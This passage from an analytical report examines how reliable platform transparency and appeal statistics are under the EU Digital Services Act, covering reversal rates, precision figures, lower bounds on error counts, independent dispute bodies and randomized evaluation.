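These figures are less reliable than they appear. Platforms report their decisions both in summary reports and in a public database with an entry for each decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for eight large platforms in the second half of 2025 and found substantial inconsistencies at all of them. TikTok's summary listed 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules, while the database listed 169 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but labelled no database entries as fully automated. X labelled almost every entry as involving no automation, although it had acted almost instantly.

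### Fifty million reversals

Users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms have therefore corrected almost 50 million individual decisions this way, far more than courts could have.

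More recent figures are higher. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and reversed the original decision in 39.1 per cent of them. This does not necessarily mean that decisions got worse. The calculation leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Including those complaints would put the overall rate between 28 per cent, if Google rejected them all, and 56 per cent, if it granted them all. The figures also do not separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about human ones.

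The online retailer Shein reversed 93.5 per cent of the decisions that users complained about, and Google Shopping reversed 90.3 per cent. These high rates may mean that the companies' software is very poor, or that sellers send missing documents with their complaints, in which case the first decisions may have been reasonable on the information available.

### What 100 successful appeals reveal

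A reversal rate is not an error rate, because it covers only the decisions that people appeal. Suppose the benefit agency wrongly stops payments to 2,000 people, only 5 per cent of them appeal, and all those who appeal win. The agency corrects 100 errors, but the other 1,900 go undetected.

The reversal rate depends on who else appeals. In the table below, everybody whose benefit the agency rightly stopped loses their appeal.

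| Wrong decisions out of 100,000 | Successful appeals | Unsuccessful appeals | Reversal rate | Errors left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 per cent | 1,900 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 300 | 25 per cent | 1,900 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 900 | 10 per cent | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 10 per cent | 9,900 |

The first three rows describe the same software making the same mistakes. The last two rows have the same reversal rate, although one agency makes five times as many errors as the other. An agency can also lower its reversal rate by rejecting good appeals, which makes the rate a bad target for managers.

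The agency would learn much more by re-examining a random sample of decisions. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors, of which on average 19 would concern people who had not appealed. If an independent team checks the 1,000 against payslips and finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent, which means the agency has wrongly stopped between 1,200 and 3,100 people's benefits. At 10 per check, this costs 10,000, a hundredth of the cost of checking everybody.

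### Platforms in reverse order

Platforms must also report precision, which for removals is the share that were correct. Most seem to estimate it by having experts re-examine a sample, though the DSA does not prescribe a method. The table combines Maynard's complaint figures with the precision figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, both for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Complaints decided | Reversed after a complaint | Precision of automated moderation, as the platform reports it |
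|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6 per cent | 86.4 per cent (excluding adverts) |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8 per cent | 94.0 per cent |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2 per cent | 97.6 per cent |

Ranking these three platforms by reversal rate puts YouTube first and TikTok last, while ranking them by precision gives the opposite order. The two measures can therefore produce opposite rankings, though three platforms are too few to establish a pattern, and platforms may measure precision differently.

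YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its reviewers are strict or that it receives many complaints without merit. In those six months, it suspended about 1.5 million users for making "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which accounted for nearly all such suspensions across the platforms. That fits the second explanation, unless some of those users had valid complaints.

### Reversals as a minimum count

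Appeals can still prove that a system is worse than its operator promised. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, set out the reasoning. All three work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical. If a platform reverses R decisions, and a share e of those reversals did not correct real mistakes (perhaps the platform was being generous), then the number of wrong decisions F must satisfy

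F ≥ (1 − e) × R

The number of justified reversals on appeal is a minimum for the number of mistakes, however few people appeal and however untypical they are, because mistakes that nobody appeals can only add to the total. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, promises that at most 3 per cent of removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000, or 4.7 per cent. It has broken its promise unless more than 36 per cent of those reversals were undeserved.

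Successful appeals can show the minimum error rate, but not how much higher the real rate is. The benefit agency's 100 successful appeals prove an error rate of at least 0.1 per cent, which is not much use when the real rate is 2 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues accept that only sampling can reveal what happened to people who did not appeal.

The count of reversals also has to cover the same decisions as the error estimate it is compared with. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions. If 2.4 per cent of its 259 million own-initiative actions were wrong, as its precision figure implies, there would be only 6.2 million mistakes to reverse. The gap does not necessarily mean TikTok did anything wrong, since complaints may concern earlier decisions, human decisions, or refusals to remove somebody else's post. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely explanation when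 a count looks too high.

EU law does little to help outsiders apply this test. Platforms must report accuracy after the event but need not commit to a target beforehand, so outsiders have no commitment to check the results against. The law also does not define accuracy. A platform could calculate it as the share of decisions that no complaint overturned, and would then look more accurate whenever it rejected a complaint.

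### Outside reviewers and missing posts

In the second half of 2025, platforms' own complaint systems handled about 3,000 complaints for every dispute that users took to an independent body. Maynard reports that 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 disputes those bodies decided went against the platform, which appears to reflect very badly on the platforms' reviewers.

The 85.5 per cent figure may well be high simply because it includes many cases that platforms lost by default. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre saw the disputed content in only 2,907 cases, and disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of them. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those defaults as losses would raise the platforms'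 failure rate from 59 to 88 per cent.

The centre disagreed with platforms' decisions to remove posts in 52 per cent of the cases it could review. For account suspensions the figure was 35 per cent, but the centre had received the content in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 disputes it was entitled to consider. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension.

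A default ruling is of limited use to someone who has lost an account. The centre's decisions do not bind platforms, and it does not consistently learn whether platforms comply. Although the user formally has access to later review, nobody has examined whether the suspension was right, because the reviewer lacks the record needed to judge it.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Most of these studies observed organisations at a single point in time or counted what they published, so it is hard to tell what effects a law had. Canadian assessments might have improved because departments brought in lawyers, or because staff had already completed a few. Route Fifty reports that New York City's latest register of its own algorithmic tools lists a record number, which could be due to wider use of AI or more honest reporting.

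Trends on platforms are especially hard to interpret because companies change their rules. Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 per cent during 2025 after policy changes, according to research cited in the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. Such a cut could sharply reduce complaints without making any individual decision more accurate, and someone who saw only the complaints might credit the DSA for the drop.

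Random selection can separate these explanations. Agarwal and colleagues describe a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its draft decisions for an extra quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. This suggests that a sensible-looking check can achieve very little, though the result may not apply to software because people wrote those decisions.

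New York could use the same method. It could randomly choose 200 employers to inspect, leave another 200 uninspected for a year, and then count the published audits in each group. If inspection raised the share of employers with a published audit from 5 to 13 per cent, the city would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To learn whether applicants were treated more fairly, it would also have to compare whom the two groups hired.
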